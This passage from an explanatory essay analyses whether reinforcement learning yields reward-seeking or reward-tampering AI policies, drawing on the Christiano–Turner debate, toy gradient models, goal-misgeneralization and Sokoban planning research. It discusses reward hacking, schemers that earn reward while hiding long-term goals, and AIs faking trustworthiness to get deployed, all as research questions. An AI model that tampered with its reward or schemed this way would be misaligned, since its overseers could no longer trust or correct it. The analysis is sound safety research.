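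Christiano thinks designers could avoid gaps like this between reward and the task only with extraordinary effort. People who rate a language model's answers overlook some errors and prefer some styles, so a model that works out what its raters will prefer can usually score a little higher than one that only tries to answer well. Christiano thinks a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world earns the most reward by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward, so gradient descent will tend to produce such a policy over time.

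Turner objected that a policy's higher score is a reason for gradient descent to find it, but doesn't explain how gradient descent would do so. In the sofa example, the robot may learn only a habit of staying away from sofas, which requires no idea of the person's line of sight, let alone of reward. If the person also overlooked cans behind the curtain, the robot could learn a separate habit about curtains. Christiano's conclusion depends on training turning many small corrections like these into one general habit of working out what will earn reward.

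### What incomplete exploration can protect

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the human brain as a reinforcement learner, defended part of Turner's position, including the point that a well-designed agent won't try everything. In such an agent's first examples, reward correlates closely with completing the task and perfectly with itself. The agent might therefore come to want the task, the reward or both, and Byrnes considers it hard to predict which. If it came to want mainly the task, and later understood its own training, it could deliberately avoid situations where reward doesn't depend on completing the task, much as people avoid addictive drugs.

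Christiano answered that incomplete exploration protects a task goal only if reward and task agree perfectly in everything the learner does try, which is an extremely strong condition. Another participant in the discussion explained that if reward matched the task everywhere except where the AI seized control of the reward, a learner could keep its task goal by never seizing control. If there are always small deviations, the learner cannot avoid them. The robot can stay away from the button, but it has to do something about the cans in every run. Byrnes agreed that this holds if other things are equal, but added that they may not be. For instance, regularization, a pressure towards simpler networks that designers often add to training, could favour a policy that consistently earns slightly less reward.

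The difference between a rare, large reward and a frequent, small one shows up in the softmax calculation used earlier for a one-in-a-million act of tampering worth 100. Suppose that ordinary attempts earn 1, and that the policy makes 1% of its attempts with reward in mind and earns 1.01 from them. The slope of expected reward with respect to the logit for reward-seeking is

$$p(1-p)(1.01-1) = 0.01\times 0.99\times 0.01 \approx 0.0001$$

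This is the same expected push as for tampering itself. But 100,000 episodes will probably contain no tampering, whereas they will contain about 1,000 reward-seeking attempts. If rewards vary widely between episodes, it can take a long time to detect a difference of 0.01, but the learner is at least sampling the behaviour it would have to learn from.

### Which motives training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a general way to reason about which motives training will strengthen. Mallen and Shlegeris use "cognitive patterns" to mean computations inside a network that affect what it does. A pattern's influence is how much the network's actions depend on it, which one can roughly measure by removing the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of those actions change. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever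 actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. They intend this as a description of behaviour and do not assume that the network contains a separate part for each motive.

Their model has two components. The first is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. The second is that other factors, which they call implicit priors, make some patterns more likely than others from the start. To apply the first component, they draw a graph of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges its work. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, these determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when the company deploys the agent. An agent that cares only about writing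 correct code will fail the tests that are wrong, so it earns less reward than one that also satisfies those tests and tailors its work to what the reward model scores highly.

Three kinds of motivation would earn the maximum in this example:

- A fitness-seeker aims at keeping its influence, or at something that closely causes this, such as reward.
- A schemer has some long-term goal of its own and earns reward in order to keep its influence until it can pursue that goal.
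- A kludge is a collection of narrow motives, such as passing faulty tests when there are any, that together produce the best-paid behaviour.

All three could behave identically throughout training, so the amount of reward they earn cannot determine which one emerges. The robot that has learned separate habits about sofas and curtains is becoming a kludge. Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to make kludges less likely. When an agent meets a new kind of task, none of its narrow motives fits, but it may well be able to predict which actions would score highly. A general motive such as reward-seeking lets it act on that prediction at once, and the update then strengthens that motive. They compare this to pretraining, in which a language model learns general patterns more than it memorizes particular texts, because a general pattern helps with many texts and so receives many more updates.

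This argument depends on how varied the training is. Mallen and Shlegeris consider it highly plausible that developers will use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one narrow motive for each would earn the maximum reward, or close to it. They also accept much of Turner's point about exploration. They say many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the tricks that would have been rewarded. An agent penalised early on for a crude trick might never try the subtle version that would have worked. If training depends this heavily on its own history, they don't expect their model to be much use.

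In one of their examples, an agent wants to increase the reward recorded in its log files. If it does so by passing more tests, the reward used in training also rises, and training strengthens the motive. If it edits the log files without changing the reward used in training, training doesn't strengthen the motive. The motive can therefore grow for a long time through ordinary work and then lead to tampering that brings no reinforcement.

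### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about varied training into equations. The model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, according to whether the policy reasons about how to obtain reward. Let $p$ be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $a$ the average reward of such attempts, and $b$ the average reward of the others. The model calls $a$ and $b$ skills, because both can improve with practice. Expected reward in one environment is

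$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b, \qquad p=\sigma(z),\quad a=\sigma(x),\quad b=\sigma(y)$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $z$, $x$ and $y$ in whatever direction increases $J$. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z}=p(1-p)(a-b),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x}=p\,a(1-a),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y}=(1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

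Suppose that 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and earn 0.6 on average, while ordinary attempts earn 0.4. The slope for the inclination to seek reward is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. The slope for ordinary skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24. It is 120 times as large, mainly because nearly all the attempts are ordinary. If training adjusts all three numbers at the same rate, ordinary attempts will earn as much as reward-seeking ones by the time the share of reward-seeking attempts has risen to about 1.003%. That share starts to fall once ordinary attempts earn more.

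Adding a second environment shifts the balance towards reward-seeking if the inclination to seek reward carries over between environments and ordinary skill does not. A robot that has learned to work out what the person will press for can do the same in a kitchen, where its habits about sofas are no use. If the inclination carries over completely and ordinary skill not at all, each environment adds another 0.002 to the push on $z$, while the push on ordinary skill within each environment stays at 0.24. The two pushes are then equal at the start of training if there are 120 environments.

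Starting level is not yet enough to win, because ordinary skill soon closes the gap of 0.2 that gave reward-seeking its advantage. Following the equations forward for identical environments gives these results:

| What carries over | Environments | Share of reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Rises from 1% to 1.003%, then falls |
| Inclination to seek reward | 120 | Rises to about 1.6%, then falls |
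| Inclination to seek reward | 320 | Becomes the usual kind of attempt |
| Inclination and skill at it | 120 | Becomes the usual kind of attempt |

In the last row, unlike in the second, practising reward-seeking in any environment improves it in all of them, so it stays ahead of ordinary skill. Reward-seeking can even overtake ordinary skill after starting with no advantage, if the policy gets better at it quickly enough.

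The number of environments required also depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start. If $p$ were 0.1% instead of 1%, the two would start level at 1,200 environments instead of 120. *Physics of RL* found the same general pattern in simulations where the environments differed from one another, with a lower starting probability requiring more variety before reward-seeking took over. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

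*Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic. In its model, getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve reward-seeking attempts at it, although a robot that grips cans more firmly would presumably benefit whatever its motive. If ordinary skill did help reward-seeking attempts, reward-seeking would win more easily. But the model also assumes that reward-seeking has no drawback. One reader pointed out that if reward-seeking only adds a layer of reasoning on top of ordinary skill, a policy might do better to put the same effort into the skill. The proposed test is to train a language model to reason about reward slightly more often, put it through reinforcement learning in one environment and then in several, and measure what carries over.

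The factor $p$ in the slope for $z$ matters most for the dispute with Turner. As in the softmax example, the slope is zero when $p$ is zero, however many environments there are, so learning in the model still requires exploration. But the policy has to sample a way of thinking that it can apply to any task, and it can earn its reward honestly while doing so, and no attempt in the model involves tampering.

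The equations also don't imply that a reward-seeker will tamper. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes distinguished a policy that treats the reward process as something it can change from one that plans as if it were fixed. The second would exploit a bad scoring rule without thinking of rewriting it. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, followed up the behavioral selection model with *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), which considers an AI that seeks the very number its training algorithm uses. If such an AI found a bug that let it overwrite that number, it would do so even if its tests failed. But Redwood Research considers several related motives just as plausible, including a desire to be deployed, which could lead an AI to give up reward to look trustworthy. Each of these motives would earn high reward in training, so the selection argument favours all of them, but only some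 would lead an AI to tamper at the first opportunity.

### A head start for honest motives

Christiano's argument compares a policy that seeks reward with one that pursues the task and earns less. Often the two will earn the same. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), from an AI safety research group, examines what happens then. In a softmax policy, each update changes the logit of option $i$ in proportion to

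$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the option's current probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. If two motives earn the same reward, the brackets are equal, and whichever motive is more common gets the larger push. That makes it more common still.

Suppose a policy fails in 97% of its attempts and earns nothing for them. In 2% it succeeds because it wants to do the task, and in 1% because it wants reward. Either kind of success earns 1. By the time training has reduced failures to 10%, the ratio of task-motivated to reward-motivated successes has grown from 2:1 to about 16:1. If the starting shares were swapped, reward-seeking would gain the same lead, and an observer who saw only the rewards could not tell the two runs apart.

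Geodesic also models a case in which cheating earns more reward than honest work. Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, while a trick that earns the reward without doing the task always works. If the two start out equally common, the policy learns the trick. If the trick starts out rare enough, the policy first becomes good at honest work, and the trick replaces it only after much more training. With enough training, the policy in this model always ends up choosing the option with the highest reward, as Christiano's argument would predict. But if the trick starts out rare and training stops early enough, the policy is still honest. When Geodesic simulated learning from small samples of attempts, runs from the same starting point produced different policies, depending on what the policy happened to try in its first few steps.

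### Evolution and blue walls

Turner's best-known objection to the selection argument is that selecting for X does not in general produce something that pursues X. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, roughly the number of descendants they leave, yet most people don't aim to leave as many as possible. Christiano replied that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and that further selection would make it stronger.

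The toy model also suggests that the analogy with evolution is much weaker for a policy that already has the concept of reward and sometimes acts on it. For nearly all of human history, nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so no one could act on it and selection had no fitness-seeking behaviour to strengthen. Evolution could only strengthen desires for things that went along with fitness, such as food and sex. Likewise, a robot with no concept of reward could not act on it, so training could only strengthen desires for things that went along with reward.

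Turner's other objection builds on the example of the red object, which training favours as strongly as reward if the two always go together. One might argue that the robot will at some point think "if I bin this can, I'll get reward", bin it, and have that thought reinforced. Turner asked why the robot should not equally think that binning the can will lead to a blue wall, if the room has one, and come to pursue blue walls. In a white room, however, the thought about walls would give the robot no reason to pick up the can, while the thought about reward still would. Varied training therefore eliminates most of the things that accompany reward by coincidence, but not the thought "bin the can", which works in every room. Reward-seeking has an advantage over tidying only where there are small gaps of the kind Christiano proposed, such as the overlooked cans under the sofa.

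Turner had allowed for some of this in 2022. If an agent trains on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task can reinforce thinking about reward, while each reinforces its own methods only narrowly. Turner added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do whatever earned the reward.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows a network learning to pursue something that accompanied reward instead of the source of the reward. The small networks in the experiment were trained from scratch with PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so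 the agent cannot memorize a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It picked up the coin only slightly more often than if the coin had been invisible. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the network had learned to move right.

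PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different things. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest just in front of the end wall. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic had not learned that the coin produced the reward, and the actor was not pursuing what the critic valued.

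This supports Turner's claim that something that accompanies reward can take its place. It does less damage to Christiano's argument, which assumes that the two sometimes occur separately in training. Langosco and colleagues created such mismatches by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much better at going for the coin. More randomization helped further.

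The result from a second game was less favourable to Christiano's argument. A mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, so the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. How much something that accompanies reward must diverge from it before agents stop relying on it therefore varies from task to task, and Christiano's argument gives no way to predict this.

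In a third game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent was usually short of keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting a key had never itself earned reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than reward.

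These agents could hardly have become reward-seekers in the relevant sense. They saw only the game screen, had never read about reward, and had no known representation of the process that produced it. When altering 2% of the levels corrected the CoinRun agent, it learned to pursue the coin. The experiments show that training on small mismatches can make a policy switch from pursuing one visible target to pursuing another, but they don't show whether it can make a policy pursue the reward itself.

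### Learners that have already read about reward

Turner's argument relied on the order in which a learner acquires its ideas. People come to care about their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Turner expected an AI likewise to develop goals related to its tasks before it understood reward. This is reasonable for a robot that starts with random weights.

In 2025 Turner acknowledged that it does not hold for language models. Pretraining exposes them to a lot of text about rewards, scores, tests and graders, so they have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. A model can therefore think about what its grader will reward in its first training episode, which means that $p$ starts above zero in the toy model. If the attempt goes well, the update can reinforce that thought along with everything else that led to the answer. *Physics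 of RL* reports that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in practice.

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely for two further reasons. Pretraining text contains the stereotype that clever AIs always try to maximize their reward, and a model that represents itself as a clever AI may behave that way. Language models have also turned out to be easy to steer, so a developer who wanted one to prioritize reward could probably just tell it to.

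A thought that mentions reward is not always a sign of reward-seeking. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying how AIs talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Reinforcing such a sentence could strengthen any of these tendencies.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a model that puts reward first. Turner would count this as wrong if, across a range of tasks, a model chose getting more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it could not do both. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without anyone having instructed it or trained it specifically to maximize reward. A second prediction, about the cause of such behaviour, could be tested by repeating any such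 result with a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI. This would show whether the behaviour came from the rewards or from what the model had read about AI.

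## The case that a trained policy can plan or learn on its own

Christiano's argument concerns the motives that training strengthens, but Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objects to an earlier step in Turner's reasoning. Turner limited the original claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which only strengthen whatever led to reward. Branwen replies that "model-free" describes the training algorithm, not what it produces. If the network has enough capacity and the tasks call for it, REINFORCE can produce a policy that models its surroundings and uses the model to get reward. Branwen points out that evolution cannot plan either, yet it produced people who plan when they want to win at Go.

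This makes such a policy possible, but doesn't mean every long training run will produce one. Branwen accepts that the result depends on the network, the data and the amount of training, and that a policy with a model might use it to pursue something other than reward. The objection still weakens the argument from exploration, because a policy that can learn or plan by itself may discover tampering with much less trial and error than the algorithm that trained it would need, and perhaps with none.

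### A bandit whose arms swap

Branwen's example is a two-armed bandit, a test problem modelled on slot machines. At each step the learner pulls one of two arms and receives a reward of 1 or nothing. Suppose the left arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the right arm 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

The first example is a simple network without memory, which REINFORCE has trained to pull the left arm 99% of the time. If the designers freeze its weights and the arms' rewards then swap, it keeps pulling left, and its average reward falls from about 0.79 to about 0.21. If they let training continue, it has to unlearn this habit. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the kind of softmax policy used earlier, average updates take about 900 pulls to make it equally likely to choose either arm. This network fits Turner's description well, because it repeats the action that reward strengthened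 in the past.

A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. Suppose it receives its previous action and reward as inputs, and the same algorithm trains it through many swaps. After training, it can respond to a swap even with its weights frozen. It pulls the wrong arm a few times, receives nothing, and changes arms.

Probability theory gives the best moment to change. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the arms have just swapped, and ignore any further swaps. The odds of a swap are then 1 to 99. The old arm fails 80% of the time if the arms have swapped and 20% of the time if they have not, so each failure multiplies the odds by four. Each payment divides them by four. After $f$ failures and $s$ payments,

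$$\text{odds of a swap} = \frac{1}{99}\times 4^{\,f-s}$$

| Failures in a row | Probability of a swap | Expected reward, old arm | Expected reward, other arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 72% | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The fourth failure makes the policy switch arms. The worse arm still gives a reward now and then, so after a real swap it takes about seven pulls on average for failures to outnumber rewards by four. That is far fewer than 900, and no weights change in the meantime. Branwen concludes that REINFORCE has here produced a second learning algorithm that does aim at reward.

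A counter that adds one for each failure, subtracts one for each reward and switches arms when it reaches four would make exactly the same choices as the network, so the behaviour alone doesn't prove that the network calculates probabilities. Branwen suggests that a rule of roughly this kind, which needs little compute, could replace the trained network. Such a rule could handle swapping arms forever, but it could never discover a third source of reward.

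### Learning with frozen weights

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks like this one with A2C, the policy-gradient method that Leike and colleagues also used. They call the approach deep meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning algorithm trains a network that learns to run another. In their first experiment, every episode offered 100 pulls on a new pair of arms, each with a randomly chosen chance of giving a reward. After 20,000 episodes they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs. The best-tuned networks lost less reward to bad choices than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem.

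When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance. A policy can learn in this way only if it can observe its reward or something correlated with it. A robot could learn from a click that it hears whenever someone presses its button. If the press only sent a signal to a training computer elsewhere, the robot would have nothing to learn from during the run.

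A robot that can observe its reward might start tampering after a single accident. If its network has learned to repeat whatever was just rewarded, it could knock the button once and keep pressing it for the rest of the run. With PPO, in the earlier example, it took about 72 acts of tampering to raise the chance of tampering from one in a million to one in two. The accident could also happen after training, which matters if the designer is relying on the button staying untouched during training.

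The learned procedure can also include its own exploration strategy. In another of the 2016 experiments, the network had eleven arms to choose from and five pulls per episode. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, and the position of the best arm changed between episodes. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount indicated which arm gave 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first, even though its expected reward was 0.55 and that of any other arm was 1.4, and then to pull the best arm four times. This strategy averages 20.55 per episode, compared with 11 for trying the other ten arms in turn until one gives 5.

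Turner treats exploration as more or less random when estimating how rarely a learner would press the button. A policy that had learned to test unfamiliar objects might press the button to find out what it does. It would still have to try tampering before learning that tampering yields reward, but the first press would be deliberate, and its probability could be far higher than one in a million.

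A third experiment comes closer to learning without trial. Wang and colleagues adapted a classic study in which a monkey chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hides food. Their network saw two unfamiliar images and had to turn towards one of them. Throughout an episode, choosing one image gave a reward of 1 and choosing the other gave −1. A successful network always chose the rewarded image from the second choice onwards. If its first choice had been wrong, it switched to an image it had never chosen and so had never been rewarded for. The test images had not appeared in training. With the better of two network designs, 43% of training runs reached this level.

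So a policy trained by a model-free method can come to prefer an act that has never been rewarded. But this policy had practised this kind of inference over very many episodes, each with exactly one good image. The learned procedure depends on such regularities. Networks trained on pairs of arms whose chances of reward always added up to 100% did worse than other networks when the two chances were independent. If the buttons in a robot's training rooms had never affected its reward, the robot might equally well learn that buttons are not worth testing.

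The same group proposed in 2018 that the brain works similarly, with the chemical dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex to run a faster learning procedure of its own. Experiments on mice have since given this idea some support. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, mice had to track which choice was more likely to be rewarded. Improving over many sessions required changes in the connections between neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex, but once the mice were experts, they could learn from trial to trial without such changes.

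### From learning to planning

Psychologists and neuroscientists use a two-step task to tell planning apart from habit. Wang and colleagues gave their network a version in which the first action leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B 25% of the time, while a second action does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the learner takes the second action, happens to land in room A and is rewarded. If it only repeats rewarded actions, it will take the second action again. If it plans using the odds of reaching each room, it will switch to the first action, which is more likely to lead to room A, and this is what the network did.

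This evidence is weaker than it appears. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed in simulations that model-free strategies can imitate planning in this task. For instance, a learner could notice which of the two rooms is currently the good one and keep a separate habit for each case. Wang's group acknowledged in 2018 that their results could not rule out such a strategy.

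They therefore designed a harder test. The new world had 32 states with two actions in each, and its layout never changed. At the start of every episode, the researchers shuffled the rewards among the states, so that one state was worth 5, ten were worth 1, and the other 21 were worth -1. The network received the full list of rewards as input. It had five steps to process the list before making five moves. The rewards can be arranged in about 1.4 billion ways, far more than the number of training episodes, so the network could not have memorized a habit for each.

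The network scored close to the best possible on arrangements it had never seen. It beat an agent that took the shortest path to the state worth 5, so it had learned to take account of the rewards and penalties along the way. Its estimate of the reward to come grew more accurate over the five steps before it moved. The network could go to the state worth 5 without first stumbling on it, because the list showed where the reward was and it had learned the layout through long practice.

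The parallel with tampering is close but incomplete. If the list had shown a reward of 5 for the state in which the robot presses its button, such a network would probably have gone to the button. But the network's actions could not change the list, and it never had to infer where reward came from.

### A network that plans how to push boxes

The most detailed evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In the version that most of these researchers used, four boxes have to reach four targets on a board with eight by eight playable squares.

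Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with a policy-gradient method and a learned baseline. The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Nobody gave it the rules of the game or a planning algorithm. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels, while an agent that plans with an explicit model solved 84% in the same set-up. The recurrent network's performance fell by only 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven.

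Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One of their criteria was that a planner should benefit from more time to think. When they made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, with the board unchanged, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. Extra time would not obviously help a network that only followed fixed habits. But complicated rules of thumb might also produce this behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network.

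In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes used the activity at that square alone to predict whether the player would step onto it later in the episode, and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. They did far better than similar probes given only the board, which means that the network had already computed much of what it was going to do.

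When the researchers drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network first formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one that avoided an obstacle. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the routes matched its later moves increasingly well.

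Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used these routes by altering them. They built levels where a short and a long route led to the same result, and the network normally took the short one. Each probe had identified a pattern of activity that stood for "never" and one for each direction. The researchers added the "never" pattern to squares along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They did this separately in each of the three layers.

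When the researchers altered the player's route, the network took the long route to solve the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they altered a box's route, it did so in 56% to 81%. Patterns of similar strength from untrained probes succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for boxes. The network's later activity showed new routes that matched the alterations, so they had apparently changed its plan rather than just pushed it off course.

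### Whether the network searches

A policy may form a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search as producing several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes, and choosing the best. They trained their own copy of the network and could predict where it would push boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles before a push that it could not undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours, so they seem to have given it more time to plan. But the researchers found no sign that it assigned a value to each plan and compared them, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense.

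Some of the same researchers later found a mechanism closer to search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traced plans to groups of units, with each group representing movement in one direction. High activity at a square means a box there will move that way. The weights between these units extend a route one square at a time, following the rules of movement, and so contain part of a model of the game. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity travels back along it and erases the last few steps. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

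The researchers tested this account by clearing the memory of the 59 units that seemed to carry plans. The share of levels solved fell by about 58%, compared with about 11% when they cleared the other 37 units. They also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could then solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same main components in four other networks they trained independently.

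*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves mathematically that reinforcement learning can teach transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to search.

The Sokoban network is a good example of what Branwen described, because a model-free algorithm produced a policy that contains part of a model and uses it to choose actions. It also illustrates Branwen's caveat that such a policy need not aim at reward. In training, every step carried a small reward penalty, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no trace of this penalty in the values the network gives to routes. It prefers short routes only because they connect to a target sooner. The network plans how to get boxes onto targets, and nothing in the mechanism the researchers describe represents the program that computes reward.

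### Why general agents must contain a world model

Bush and colleagues' result covers only one game, Sokoban, and they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model encoded in its policy, whatever algorithm trained it.

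The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent can see the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then open the bin", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is assumed to always respond to the same goal and history with the same action, and to achieve every goal of depth up to $n$ with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

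Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By observing how the agent acts when given different goals, one can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$\big|\hat P-P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth. At a depth of 10,001 it is within 0.0075.

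The proof works by giving the agent either-or choices. Suppose a faulty light switch works 70% of the time. An experimenter tells a robot that it can succeed if the light comes on at most 50 times in 100 tries, or if it comes on more than 50 times, but that it must commit to one of these with its first action. A competent robot will bet on more than 50. If the experimenter repeats the offer with higher and higher numbers, the best bet changes at 70, so the experimenter can tell from the robot's choices what it has learned about the switch.

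Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The model they recovered became more accurate as the agent learned to handle deeper goals, even though the agent still failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the proof to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also reduced the range of goals that the agent has to master.

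For tampering, the theorem's most important limit is that it assumes the agent is competent. The goals that reveal what an action does all require the agent to take that action. To recover what a robot knows about its button, the experimenter would have to set goals that involve pressing the button, and the robot would have to be good at them. A robot that is good only at tidying does not meet this condition, so the theorem cannot show that a robot trained away from its button will understand what the button does. In the experiment, the agent learned from a record of random moves in a world with only 100 combinations of state and action, so it had ample opportunity to find out what each one did.

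The assumption that the agent can always get from any state to any other also excludes some of the most worrying cases. If a robot took permanent control of its reward, nobody could return the world to its earlier state. The error bound is also too loose to cover rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the scoring program, the bound at a depth of 101 allows an error of about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent could be entirely unaware of the possibility. The paper also proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model, and it notes that its main result establishes that the policy contains a model, not that the policy plans with it.

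### What it would take to derive tampering

A policy that has never tried tampering with its reward could still work out how to do it if it had a model of its environment that includes the reward process, a search that finds the tampering plan, and a reason to prefer that plan to doing the task. The experiments with bandits, mazes and boxes bear on the first two conditions, but the third depends on the policy's motives.

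None of these networks has been shown to model a reward process that it can change. The bandit networks track which arm gives reward, but they cannot alter the odds. The network in the 32-state world received its rewards as a finished list. The Sokoban network has learned how boxes move and where walls stop them, but the program that rewards it lies outside the board and responds only when a push moves a box onto or off a target. These policies had no need to represent the reward process as something they could interfere with, and no opportunity to learn that they could. A language model is better placed to do so because its pretraining text describes tests, graders and the programs that run them.

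The evidence for search is stronger. The Sokoban network finds routes through levels it has never seen, and the network in the 32-state world found good paths for new arrangements of rewards. In both cases the policy had practised the individual moves, and only the combination was new. The same would be true of many acts of tampering. A robot that has often crossed rooms and pressed light switches already has every movement it needs to press its own button.

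But how far a search reaches depends on where it starts. The Sokoban network builds routes outward from boxes and targets, so if someone added a tile that doubled the score, the network would have no route to it unless further training created one. The 32-state network is more flexible because it can head for any state marked as valuable on a list, but someone has to supply the list. To derive tampering, a policy would itself have to fill in the value of the tampered state, by predicting that pressing a button would change its reward.

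Researchers could test this by extending the 32-state world. They could add levers that open and close passages, with a visible rule for what each lever does, and train a network until it could use levers it had not seen before. They could then add a lever that, under its visible rule, changes the list of rewards. If the network had never encountered such a lever in training but went straight to it and collected the new rewards, it would have derived a simple form of tampering without having experienced it.

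## How far an update changes acts that were never sampled

A policy can also come to tamper without planning. Each training update changes weights that many actions share, so it can raise or lower the probability of tampering in a policy that has never tampered. Turner's argument from exploration works only if this effect is small, while Christiano expects rewarded behaviour to carry over to new situations. A short formula gives the size of the effect for policy-gradient methods.

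### The product of two gradients

Suppose the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the algorithm updates the policy. Let $b$ be some other action in some other state $s'$, which the robot may never have taken. For a small step, the log-probability of $b$ changes by about

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(b|s') \;\approx\; \eta\,A\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b|s'),\; \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big\rangle$$

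As before, $\theta$ denotes the policy's weights and $\eta$ the learning rate. The advantage $A$ is the return minus the baseline, so it is positive if things went better than usual. Each gradient is a list with one number per weight, which gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

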